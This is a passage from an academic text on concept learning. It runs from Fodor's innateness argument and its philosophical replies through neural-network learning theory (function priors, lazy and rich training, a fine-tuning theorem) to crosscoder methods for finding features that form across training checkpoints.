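Several critics have pointed out that people learn many things without testing hypotheses, such as a phone number or an aversion to a food that once made them ill. Laurence and Margolis reply that Fodor could leave hypothesis testing out of his argument and say that any concept we don't build out of simpler ones must be innate, and that we don't build most of our concepts this way. A good reply to Fodor therefore has to explain how someone could learn a concept that isn't built out of simpler ones.

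Laurence and Margolis begin their own explanation with what makes a mental symbol mean "zebra". They borrow Fodor's theory, although they think other theories would also work. On this theory, the symbol means "zebra" because zebras reliably activate it. Other things, such as a horse in poor light, may activate it too, but only because zebras do, and the reverse isn't true. Laurence and Margolis call whatever maintains the connection between zebras and the symbol a sustaining mechanism.

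When a child first sees zebras, she stores their shape, markings and way of moving along with a new symbol. She also assumes that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, so she will stop applying the symbol to an animal if she finds out that it is really a horse. The stored details don't define the concept, because someone else could have the same concept and connect it to zebras through different details. The child has therefore acquired a primitive concept without testing any hypothesis about what it means. She learned the concept, as she would not have if a blow to the head had caused it, because she would have acquired a concept of lions if she had seen lions instead.

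Fodor objected that someone could acquire a sustaining mechanism by accident, for instance by being dropped on their head. He also pointed out that the ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they believed that stars were holes in the heavens. It seems to be luck that such a wrong theory gave them a concept of stars. Margolis and Laurence reply that these cases show only that some ways of acquiring a sustaining mechanism aren't learning. Fodor needs to show that no way of acquiring one is learning, and the child with the zebras looks like a clear counterexample.

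### Representations made from parts that represent nothing

The child could already represent shapes and markings before she saw a zebra. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea uses neural networks to argue that a learner may not need even that ability.

Fodor posed a dilemma for researchers who model the mind with neural networks. They say that a network's representations are distributed, meaning that each one is a pattern of activity across many units. Fodor asked what the representations are distributed over. If the answer is neurons, the claim is only about the brain's hardware and adds nothing to psychology. If the answer is other representations, the network builds new representations out of old ones, as in the theories Fodor had already criticised.

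Shea answers that they can be distributed over units that carry information without representing anything. One thing carries information about another if it changes the other's probability, as dark clouds do for rain. Such information is everywhere, and philosophers agree that a representation needs something more, though they disagree about what. One of Shea's examples is a network that classifies colours. Its input is twelve brightness readings, each written as an eight-digit binary number, so it has 96 input units, one for each digit. It is hard to say what a single unit could represent by itself.

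Shea's main example is NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. Before training, the patterns of activity in its hidden layer (the units between input and output) didn't fall into any relevant groups. Training adjusted the weights so that the network would produce the correct sounds. Afterwards, the hidden patterns fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the network used this distinction to work out the sounds.

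According to Shea, the vowel group came to represent vowels under either of two theories of representation. On Fodor's theory, the group represents vowels even if it also responds to letters of certain shapes, because it would do so only as a result of responding to vowels. On Shea's own theory, a pattern represents whatever condition it had to track for the network to succeed at its training task. On either theory, the network did not define vowels in terms of anything it already represented. The groups formed through many small weight adjustments, which depended on correlations between unit activity and features of the text. Shea calls this explanation causal because no step follows from the meaning of an earlier representation. The process still counts as learning because it extracts information from the examples.

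In a footnote, Laurence and Margolis deny that neural networks have any special advantage in answering Fodor. They point out that some researchers treat each unit as standing for a small feature, and these models face the same problems as definitions. Shea agrees about those models, so his reply works only for networks whose units don't represent anything by themselves. Anyone who wants to use it for another network has to show that its units meet this condition.

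Another difficulty is that the untrained hidden layer already carried some information about its input, and a probe might have been able to decode from it whether a letter was a vowel. If so, the hidden layer encoded vowels before training, and training added the two groups and the use that the rest of the network made of them. Whether NETtalk acquired the distinction or only began to use it then depends on whether something has to be used to be a representation, as Shea's theory implies.

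### The retreat to what was always possible

A defender of Fodor could accept everything Shea says about NETtalk and still point out that its final weights were a possible setting from the start. The defender can extend this argument to the networks Shea mentions that add hidden units during training. Each new unit enlarges the set of functions the network can compute, but the developers chose the rule for adding units in advance, so the defender can say that every network the rule could produce was possible all along.

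This defence is too broad, because one could say the same of any system that follows fixed rules, including one that learns by the method Shea describes. Alan Turing considered a similar puzzle in 1950. He wrote that the idea of a learning machine may seem paradoxical, because the machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and those rules never change. He answered that the rules that change during learning are more modest and hold only for a time. In a neural network, the training procedure stays the same while the weights change.

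The philosopher Georges Rey has defended something like the strong reading of Fodor, on which people are born with every concept they could ever express, and experience only makes these concepts manifest. The psychologist Susan Carey replied that this makes the claim unproblematic but empty. Nobody denies that a concept someone now has was a possible result of their development. People who ask where concepts come from want to know why one person has the concept of a carburettor and another doesn't, and saying that both could have had it doesn't explain the difference.

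### Universal computers with limited memory

Rule and Piantadosi go further and argue that, for people, the question of increasing expressive power is misplaced. Some very simple systems are universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that any computer could. Rule and Piantadosi think the human mind is universal in this sense, partly because people can learn universal systems, such as programming languages, and reason about how they behave. If concepts are computations too, the mind can already express every possible concept and has no expressive power left to gain. Since people do learn concepts, learning a concept can't consist in gaining expressive power.

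Actual people have limited memory, however. Suppose someone can combine at most five symbols at a time. They can't express a concept that needs six. But if they combine three of the symbols and name the result, then do the same with the other three, they can express the concept by combining the two names. So learning has let them express something they couldn't express before. Fodor accepted that limits of this kind could matter, but thought they were of no theoretical interest. Rule and Piantadosi reply that all actual learning happens under such limits.

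Some classes of network are universal, but the Chicken network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry out some computations whatever its weights are. Unlike the minds that Rule and Piantadosi describe, it could gain expressive power, but not through training. The example of the five symbols still applies, because a network with few layers has few steps in which to combine features. If an earlier layer learns to compute a useful combination, later layers can build on it and use their own steps for something else.

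### Possession by degrees

If every concept is expressible, we need another way to say that an adult has the concept of a carburettor and a newborn doesn't. Rule and Piantadosi propose that possession comes in degrees. For a concept c, let T(c) be the number of bits of information needed to specify it from scratch, for example the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let R(c) be the number of bits that a particular learner must still extract from its environment in order to represent it. Then:

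possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

They explain the idea with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. Each word processor has an ordinary keyboard, so a user can produce any text with any of them. But some also have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of the book, so the user only has to press these in the right order to produce it.

| Program | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text the program possesses |
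|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | almost none |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | about 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | very few | almost all |

The number of orders in which someone could press 19 buttons is 19!, and the base-2 logarithm of this is about 57. (For the sentences, Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, but they appear to have used natural logarithms there. The table has the corrected figures.)

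These programs have the same expressive power but differ greatly in what they contain. Two copies of the Chicken network could differ in the same way. Suppose one copy has only trained against best-responders, while the other once trained on a mixture of counterparts. Both have the same function class, but the second might need far fewer games against the crazy counterpart to learn to forecast dares correctly. An observer could estimate R for each copy from the number of games it needed and the information in each game.

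R can also be larger than T. Rule and Piantadosi call this anti-possession and suggest that relativity may be an example, because people's bias towards Newtonian ideas of space and time makes the theory harder to learn than its content alone would. The Chicken network may be similar. "Always dares" is a very short rule, but a network that has seen thousands of best-responders swerve when Alice's policy was to dare back might need many games to learn it.

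The measure also helps with a network whose weights are frozen. Roughly speaking, computation can rearrange information but can't create it. If a frozen language model gives a long, accurate description of something in response to a short question, most of the information in the description must already have been in its weights. If the model can give the description only after the same information is put into its input, it had little of that information before.

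One weakness of the measure is that T depends on the language used to write the shortest program. Changing from one universal language to another alters T by at most a fixed amount, but for a small concept that amount could be larger than T. A more serious weakness is that the measure doesn't distinguish awareness growth from an ordinary change of credence. It takes 10 bits to pick out a hypothesis with a credence of 1 in 1,024, but only 1 bit if the credence rises to a half. So by this measure, any evidence for a hypothesis increases the learner's possession of it. Rule and Piantadosi accept this and conclude that the line between learning a concept and changing a belief is blurrier than Fodor thought.

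This is a loss for a theory of unawareness, because R measures how far a learner is from using a hypothesis, not whether the learner has conceived of it. A forecaster who thought a coup was unlikely and then sees tanks in the street hasn't conceived of anything new. R is also infinite both for a hypothesis with a credence of zero and for one the learner cannot represent, but the definition of unawareness separates these cases.

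Another proposal, which Rule and Piantadosi credit to the philosopher Deigan, would draw a clearer line between lacking a hypothesis and having it. Some learners generate their hypotheses at random. Until such a learner happens to generate and label a particular hypothesis, it cannot reliably consider that hypothesis, even though the hypothesis was always possible. Deigan argues that the learner gains the hypothesis when it generates and labels it. However, Rule and Piantadosi note that this works only if chance plays an essential role in the learning.

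### An agent with every hypothesis from the start

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that comes as close as possible to the kind of learner Fodor had in mind. It starts with a very large stock of hypotheses and learns only by changing their probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the idea using the task of giving a probability for the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s.

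A hypothesis μ gives a probability to every possible finite sequence, and it is computable if some computer program could calculate these probabilities. There are infinitely many computable hypotheses, but one can number them and give each a weight w above zero, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. The probability of a sequence x is then the weighted sum:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

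The agent predicts the next digit by conditioning on the digits so far. If the sequence comes from one of the hypotheses on the list, the agent's predictions will almost certainly converge to the right probabilities.

Suppose 1 stands for a dare, and the hypothesis "always dares" has a weight of 1/1,024. This hypothesis gives any run of dares a probability of 1, so ξ gives the run a probability of at least 1/1,024, however long it is. That probability is the product of the agent's forecasts for each dare. Each forecast of a half or less at least halves the product, so the agent can make at most ten such forecasts. After that, it will expect a dare in every game. In general, over any sequence, the agent's total error (measured in bits) exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's weight.

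Such an agent could never become aware of a new computable hypothesis, because it already has them all. Glymour's opponents appealed to this ideal reasoner, which has several drawbacks.

The most serious problem is that no computer could run it, as an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. Suppose that some program could learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. We could then build a sequence by running the program at each step and choosing as the next digit one that it considers no more likely than the other. This sequence is computable, since a program produces it, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above a half. So for any predictor that a computer could run, there is some computable pattern that it will never learn. This applies to any neural network together with its training procedure.

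Solomonoff, and later the mathematician Leonid Levin, tried to get around this by widening the class to include hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, through better and better estimates. The weighted sum is then a member of its own class. But Sterkenburg explains that the predictions, which are ratios of these probabilities, can't always be approached from below. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but it can't guarantee that each estimate is better than the last. An agent that has to act must stop refining its estimates at some point, and if a computable rule decides when, Putnam's argument applies again.

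The choice of weights also matters a great deal. Sterkenburg notes that, for a given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two different choices of weights can be as large as you like. If the weight of "always dares" were 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the guarantee would allow the agent to be surprised by a dare up to a thousand times. The agent would be aware of the crazy counterpart but give it such low credence that, in a bargaining game with only a few rounds, Alice would do no better with its advice than with advice from an agent that had never conceived of that counterpart.

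Finally, the agent assumes that computable hypotheses are enough. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, isn't "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". If the sequence comes from a process that no program could describe, the guarantee of convergence does not apply.

### Which hypothesis spaces the argument covers

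Fodor's conclusion is true of the function class, because training can't add a function to it while the architecture stays the same. But this follows from the definition of the function class, without any premises about hypothesis testing, and we can't infer anything from it about how a particular network learns.

Whether learning can add to the reachable set depends on how much data we allow. If we allow any data, in any amount, then whatever a network could learn after its first round of training, it could also have learned from its original weights, if the developers had given it the data from the first round followed by the new data. The first round therefore adds nothing to the set, much as Fodor would predict. But if the data are limited, say to a thousand games, a function that is out of reach from the original weights may be within reach after the first round of training. The same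 point applied to the person who can combine only five symbols. Because the reachable set depends on realistic data, Fodor's argument doesn't rule out its growth.

The argument also does not prevent a network from encoding something new. To rule that out, Fodor would have to show that a network can form a new feature only by testing a hypothesis about it or by combining features it already has, and NETtalk seems to have formed new features without doing either. The 1981 version of the argument helps explain when a network comes to express something new. In that version, Fodor allowed that a mind might hold a concept as a hypothesis before the rest of the mind could use it, and that the person acquired the concept when the rest of the mind gained access to it. By that standard, if a probe could already decode the crazy counterpart from the Chicken network's activations, the network would acquire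 the concept when its forecasts began to depend on it.

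## What a fixed architecture can represent and what training can reach

Training moves a network from one function in its class to another, but it will almost never reach most of the functions in that class. Learning theorists can describe which functions a network is likely to end up with. In a few simple cases, they can also prove that training on new data will give the network a feature it lacked.

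### How often random weights give each function

A network with random weights already computes some function, though usually a useless one. Suppose you set the weights at random many times over, always drawing them from the same distribution. Some functions will come up often and others almost never. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, define the prior probability of a function f as the probability that a single draw produces it:

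P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] P_par(Θ) dΘ

Here Θ is a setting of all the weights, P_par is the distribution they are drawn from, and N(Θ) is the function the network computes with those weights. The term 1[N(Θ) = f] equals 1 if this function is f and 0 if it isn't.

Mingard and colleagues estimated this prior for small networks that take seven binary digits and answer 0 or 1. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights 100 million times and found that simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. They measured the complexity K of a function by how well a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers. The prior probability falls roughly exponentially as complexity rises:

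P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b don't depend on the function.

Conditioning these probabilities on a set of training examples rules out every function that gets any of them wrong. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, does not do this calculation, but Mingard and colleagues report that, to a first approximation, it arrives at each function as often as the conditioned probabilities predict.

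Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on half of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing on the rest. The networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple. The researchers then widened the distribution of the starting weights, which in one common type of network weakens the preference for simple functions, and those networks did significantly worse on simple targets. Every network did badly when the target was very complex.

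A network's architecture and the distribution of its initial weights give us something like a Bayesian agent's list of hypotheses, with a credence for each. However, these probabilities describe a population of networks, and each trained network computes only one function.

When two functions fit the training data equally well, the prior can determine which one a network learns. Suppose the Chicken network's input includes the counterpart's record, and its developers trained it only on games against best-responders. One function ignores the record and forecasts that any counterpart will swerve if Alice's policy is to dare back. Another makes the same forecast unless the record shows that the counterpart has dared against that policy, in which case it forecasts a dare. No such record appears in the training data, so both functions fit every game. Conditioning on the data therefore doesn't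 change the ratio of their probabilities, and the prior favors the function that ignores the record because it is simpler. Most trained networks would probably compute that function, although the architecture can also represent the other and the data contain no evidence against it.

### Support and inductive bias

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) distinguishes between a model's support and its inductive bias. The support is the range of datasets to which the model gives any probability, and the inductive bias is how it spreads probability over them. The paper's simplest example is a linear model, which can represent lines with any slope and intercept but never a curve. If the true function is a curve, more data will only make the model more certain of a wrong line. A network for recognising images has much wider support,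 and its inductive bias favours functions that suit images.

If support is the test of awareness, a function outside the support is one that nobody has conceived of, and a function inside it with a tiny probability is one that somebody has conceived of and thinks unlikely. By this test, training can never make a network aware of anything, for the same reason that Fodor's argument was trivially right about the function class. The test also depends on how the model treats errors. If the straight-line model allows for random measurement errors of any size, it gives some probability to points along a curve, even though the curve is not among its hypotheses. The points might lie on a line and have unlucky errors. A model can therefore give some data a positive probability without containing an explanation of them.

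It also matters how probable each function in the support is. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that developers should allow a very large class of functions but add a preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. One of his examples is a polynomial with many terms, trained with a penalty on each coefficient that rises steeply with the power of x. It fits a straight line if the data lie on a line, and uses the higher powers only if the data require them.

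Wilson also gives a standard bound that shows how much a low prior probability can cost. Fix the prior before looking at the data, and let h be a function whose error on each example is between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples:

true error of h ≤ training error of h + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Suppose we want 95 percent confidence that the true error of a function h is no more than 0.1 above its training error. If its prior probability P(h) is 1/1,024, about 500 examples are enough. If P(h) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the formula gives about 35,000, and if P(h) is zero, it gives no finite number. A learner may need fewer examples than the formula gives. Still, the calculation suggests that a function with a very low prior probability can be as useless to a learner with 1,000 examples as one that the architecture rules out.

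### A product that two fixed features cannot express

An example small enough to work out by hand shows the difference between a function class and the features a network currently has. The input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and the target is their product.

| x₁ | x₂ | Product | Sum | Size of the sum, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
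| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

Suppose first that the network has only a readout over the two inputs, so it computes ax₁ + bx₂ + c, and training can choose a, b and c. If the four inputs are equally common, the average squared error is the average of (ax₁ + bx₂ + c − x₁x₂)². When we multiply this out, every mixed term averages to zero. For example, x₁ times x₁x₂ is just x₂, because x₁² is 1, and x₂ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The squared terms are all that remain:

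average squared error = 1 + a² + b² + c²

The best choice is a = b = c = 0. The readout then predicts 0 for every input, with an error of 1, and more data will not reduce this error.

The last column of the table shows that the product also equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1. A small network can compute this exactly with two rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common kind of unit that passes on a sum only if it is positive. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the readout adds the two outputs and subtracts 1. The network's function class therefore contains the exact answer before training begins.

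Whether training finds the exact answer depends on where the weights start. Suppose the two units start by computing ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the readout weights start at zero. On these inputs ReLU(x₁) equals (1 + x₁)/2, so the units carry the same information as x₁ and x₂, and a readout over them still can't do better than predicting 0. Training the hidden weights as well doesn't help. The readout weights stay at zero because neither unit's output correlates with the product. The hidden weights also stay fixed, because changing them doesn't affect the network's output while the readout weights are zero. Training therefore never leaves its starting point, and the exact answer is outside the reachable set even though it is in the function class.

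If the starting weights are changed slightly so that the first unit computes ReLU(x₁ + 0.01x₂), its output is 1.01 for the input (+1, +1), 0.99 for (+1, −1), and zero for the other two inputs. The output is now slightly higher on average when the product is +1 than when it is −1, so training raises the unit's readout weight a little above zero. The hidden weights then begin to affect the error, which falls if the weight on x₂ rises. If that weight reaches 1, the unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 2 if both inputs are +1 and zero otherwise. The network has then gained a feature that detects when both inputs are +1, which it needs for the exact answer.

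After the small change, the unit's output equals (1 + x₁)(1 + 0.01x₂)/2, which includes a small multiple of the product, 0.005x₁x₂. A readout that also had x₁, x₂ and a constant could multiply the unit's output by 200, cancel the other terms and get the product exactly, with no change to the hidden weights. A probe could do the same, so in this sense the network already encoded the product. Random weights usually produce many such small differences, and a readout over a very wide layer of random units can fit almost any function. So a network with fixed features can sometimes express something new, but it may need enormous readout weights or a great deal of data.

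### Lazy and rich training

A calculation similar to the one above applies to networks of any size. Consider a single training example with input x′ and target y′, and let η be the step size. If training reduces half the squared error, one step moves each weight θ_p by η(y′ − f(x′)) times the rate at which that weight affects f(x′). To find the resulting change in the output for some other input x, multiply each weight's movement by its effect on f(x), and add up:

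change in f(x) ≈ η Θ(x, x′) (y′ − f(x′)), where Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_p)

Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much learning about x′ affects the network's answer to x. If it is large, the network treats the two inputs as similar. If it is zero, a training step on one doesn't affect the network's answer to the other.

As layers get wider, with a standard way of scaling the starting weights, each weight needs to move less and less to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel settles to a fixed function that stays the same throughout training. This is lazy training. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the known formula for where such a network ends up:

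f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

X stands for all the training inputs, y for their targets, and f₀ for the network's function before training. With only one training input, x′, the formula implies that the output for x changes by Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x′, x′) times the change in the output for x′. If training raises the output for x′ from 0.2 to 1, and that ratio is 0.5, the output for x rises by 0.4. The ratio was fixed before training, so the targets determine the network's answers but don't affect which inputs it treats as alike.

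In rich training, also called feature learning, the kernel changes. In the product example, the unit's contribution to the kernel for the inputs (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) is the product of its two outputs, because the inputs are at right angles and so the hidden weights add nothing. This product starts at 1.01 × 0.99, or almost exactly 1, and falls to 2 × 0 = 0 once the unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At first, a training step on either input would have changed the network's answers to both by nearly the same amount, but after this change the unit lets training correct one answer without changing the other.

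Wilson points out that a model with fixed features can be more flexible than any network that would fit in a computer's memory. He argues that learned features are valuable instead for the similarities they create. Suppose a network has to estimate the angle of a face in a photograph. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle can differ greatly pixel by pixel, but the deeper layers of a trained network can give them similar activations. The network can then judge an angle far from those in its training examples, which a model that compares pixels would struggle to do.

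According to Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. The size of the starting weights, the learning rate and the width together determine whether training is lazy. St-Arnaud and colleagues think the division between lazy and non-lazy training may be too simple. They trained a network with two hidden layers on text, in a setup normally classed as lazy. At a width of 10,000 units, the last hidden layer's activations moved a total distance of about 4.9, though no single unit changed by more than about 0.1. At a width of 30,000, the total was about 10.6. They also prove that the similarity between two inputs' hidden activations can't stay constant during training. The experiment is less clear than the proof, because the largest change in a single unit also grew with width, while the theory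 predicts that it should shrink. Neither result shows that the movement captures anything useful about the task.

One network can go through both kinds of training. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that learn addition where numbers wrap around to zero at some prime number, like hours on a clock. On tasks like this, networks often fit the training sums early, get other sums wrong for a long time, and then improve abruptly, a pattern researchers call grokking. Early in training, the readout quickly fits the training sums using hidden features that barely change. Later the features change, and the network finds a solution that works for new sums.

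Both solutions fit the training data, so Cullen and colleagues compare them by V(ε), the volume of nearby weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A solution with a lower λ has more of these settings around it, and with n examples a Bayesian learner favours it by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the factor is a million. But we can't use this factor to predict when a training run will reach that solution, because in grokking the data stay the same and only the training time increases. A network may therefore compute one function for a long time while the data and the prior together strongly favour another.

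### A new feature from limited data

The product example used one small network and four inputs. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) prove a much more general result for a network that already has many useful features and needs one more.

In their setting, each input x is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. The correct answers come from a teacher, a network with m + 1 ReLU units whose outputs it simply adds up:

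y = ReLU(w₁* · x) + ReLU(w₂* · x) + … + ReLU(w*_{m+1} · x)

Each w* is a list of d weights, which can be pictured as a direction in the space of inputs, and w · x means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The student network has the same number of units as the teacher, and training can change both its hidden weights and its readout weights. When fine-tuning begins, m of its units already match m of the teacher's, as though earlier training had used only those features. The remaining unit, which Boursier and Flammarion call a void feature, has a random direction and very small weights, of overall size α. They also assume that the teacher's directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

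These assumptions make the missing feature new in a strong sense. When inputs are normally distributed, their components along perpendicular directions are independent, so the student's m trained units carry no information about the missing feature. The spare unit's random direction overlaps with the feature slightly by chance. With 500 input numbers, the cosine between them is typically about 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. A probe on the hidden layer could therefore decode almost nothing about the missing feature, even though the student's architecture could represent the teacher exactly.

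During fine-tuning, the readout weights adjust much faster than the hidden weights. In the limit that the theorem covers, the readout always has its best possible values for the current hidden weights. Halving a ReLU unit's hidden weights halves its output, and doubling its readout weight makes up for it. So if α is 0.01, the readout gives the spare unit a weight about 100 times larger than a full-sized unit would need. Training changes hidden weights in proportion to the readout weight, so the changes to the spare unit's hidden weights are about 100 times larger too. Because those weights are so small, a change of a given size also turns the unit's direction 100 times further. Its direction therefore turns about 10,000 times as fast as a full-sized unit's. As α goes to zero, the spare unit turns while the trained units stay where they are.

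The theorem says where the spare unit ends up. Let n be the number of fine-tuning examples and t the training time. There are fixed constants C and k such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the spare unit's starting direction:

cosine between the spare unit and the missing direction ≥ 1 − e^(−k(t − Cm)), for all t ≥ Cm

This holds if m is above a fixed minimum, d ≥ Cm² ln(1/δ), and n ≥ C(d + ln(1/δ)). The cosine approaches 1, so the student recovers the missing feature. The delay is about Cm because the spare unit initially moves at a rate of only roughly 1/m.

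The student needs on the order of d examples to learn the missing feature, however many features it already has. This is roughly what one would expect, since a single direction consists of d numbers. Learning all m + 1 directions from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. Earlier training therefore lets the student learn a function that it could not have learned from the same amount of new data alone. The earlier task had nothing to do with the missing feature, and helped only because it saved the student from having to learn everything else again.

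Boursier and Flammarion also ran simulations with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples. They drew the teacher's directions at random, so they weren't exactly at right angles. The outcome depended heavily on which weights could move, and how fast:

| How they trained the student | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Readout weights only | The error on new inputs never fell below a certain level |
| All weights, at one learning rate | It fitted the training data but damaged the old features |
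| Readout first, then all weights | It did well early on, then got worse as the old features deteriorated |
| Hidden weights 1,000 times slower than the readout | It learned the new feature and kept the old ones |
| All weights, with a penalty for moving the hidden ones | It learned the new feature and kept the old ones |
| All weights, from a random start | It fitted the training data but had a much larger error on new inputs |

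All of these methods except the one that trained only the readout reached almost zero training error. They started with the same function class and mostly the same weights, but learned different functions. Performance suffered even when the old features had changed so little that their cosine with their original directions was about 0.997. Wilson argues that networks can do reasonably well on new data without the particular preferences of training methods, and he cites experiments in which randomly guessing weights until a setting fits the training data does nearly as well as ordinary training. Those experiments concern networks that start from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain useful features, and there the training method evidently matters.

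The theorem depends on several conditions that real networks may not meet. If d isn't large compared with m², the spare unit may start in a region where training leads it to a wrong direction, where it stays. Assuming that the directions are at right angles makes the proof manageable, but Boursier and Flammarion say that a weaker condition on the angles would be enough. The spare unit is harder to drop, because a student with only m units couldn't compute the teacher's function with any weights. Its developers would have to change the architecture by adding a unit.

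Boursier and Flammarion argue that pre-training tends to leave spare units behind, because a network usually has more units than it needs and training shrinks the ones it doesn't use. To check this, they pre-trained a network of 100 units on a teacher with 20 features, then fine-tuned it on ten of those features plus a new one, using 8,000 examples. The methods that had worked in the idealised version again learned the new feature with little damage to the old ones, but needed more examples and training time.

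### What theory leaves open for large transformers

Large language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine information from different positions in a text, and no theorem of this kind covers them. Boursier and Flammarion proved their result for one new feature, two layers of weights and normally distributed inputs. They leave the case of several new features at once for future work, and note that learning several units together is still largely unsolved in general settings. They also don't prove the result for students with many spare units, although their simulations suggest that it would hold. In a transformer, a feature may be a pattern across many units, so it isn't obvious what would correspond to the spare unit.

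The theorems that do apply to very wide networks mostly concern lazy training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that such a theorem may explain why training succeeds at large width without explaining how features form. The function prior doesn't help much either. Mingard and colleagues could estimate it for networks with 128 possible inputs, but 100 million random draws can only find functions with a prior probability of at least about one in 100 million, so nobody could estimate the prior probability of a competent language model this way.

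Wilson is more optimistic about theory, and some of his claims extend to language models. Researchers have computed bounds like the one above for models with billions of weights, using the size of the compressed model in place of a prior probability. But these bounds concern how often a trained model will be wrong on data like its training data, so they would be the same whether the model formed new features or made better use of old ones. Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why networks learn features as efficiently as they do.

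The results on lazy and rich training and the new theorem also do not cover a model whose weights stay frozen while its input grows. Wilson says that transformers learn during training how to learn from their input, and he stresses that the representations they use to do this are not fixed. It is an open question in the theory whether a longer input can produce a feature that the frozen weights did not already provide for. It is also an open question, for now, whether ordinary fine-tuning of a large transformer, with one learning rate for all its layers, adds features in the way that Boursier and Flammarion prove for their small one.

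## Observations of features forming in pretraining and fine-tuning

Theoretical results do not settle whether a large transformer gains new features as it trains, but researchers can look for them. The developers of some language models publish checkpoints saved during pretraining, the long first round of training on large amounts of text, so anyone can run the same sentence through an early and a late copy of one model and compare the activations. A feature found only in the late copy would be like a new piece of vocabulary in models of unawareness with many state spaces, because the network would now distinguish inputs that it used to treat alike.

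Features are hard to find because a language model seems to have many more of them than it has units, so a single unit takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. But if you fit a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint, you get separate dictionaries and have to guess which features correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once.

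### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder handles one token of text at a time:

1. Run the text through every checkpoint and record the activations for that token at the same layer.
2. The encoder multiplies each checkpoint's activations by their own set of weights, adds up the results across checkpoints, and sets anything too small to zero. This gives each feature i a single strength f_i, which all the checkpoints share.
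3. The decoder has a direction W_i^c for each feature i at each checkpoint c. It rebuilds the activations at c by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

A fitting program adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖W_i^c‖

x_c stands for the true activations at checkpoint c, x̂_c for the reconstructed ones, and ‖ ‖ for length. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second, with weight λ, discourages using many features at once.

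A feature's decoder norm at a checkpoint is the length of its direction there. If nothing in an early checkpoint's activations correlates with the feature, a long direction there would add errors and increase the penalty, so fitting shrinks it towards zero. Researchers compare two checkpoints using the relative decoder norm, the later norm divided by the sum of both. A value near 0 means that the feature is mostly in the earlier checkpoint, near 1 that it is mostly in the later one, and around 0.5 that it is in both.

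Suppose a crosscoder for five checkpoints of the Chicken network has a feature that is active when the record shows a counterpart daring against someone who dares back. Its norms might be as follows:

| Checkpoint | Decoder norm | Relative to the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The feature appears at the third checkpoint, persists at the fourth and has nearly faded by the fifth. The 0.60 in the second row is meaningless because the ratio is informative only if at least one of the norms is sizeable, and the feature is absent from both checkpoints. A feature's direction can also change while its norm stays the same. The cosine between its directions at two checkpoints measures this change.

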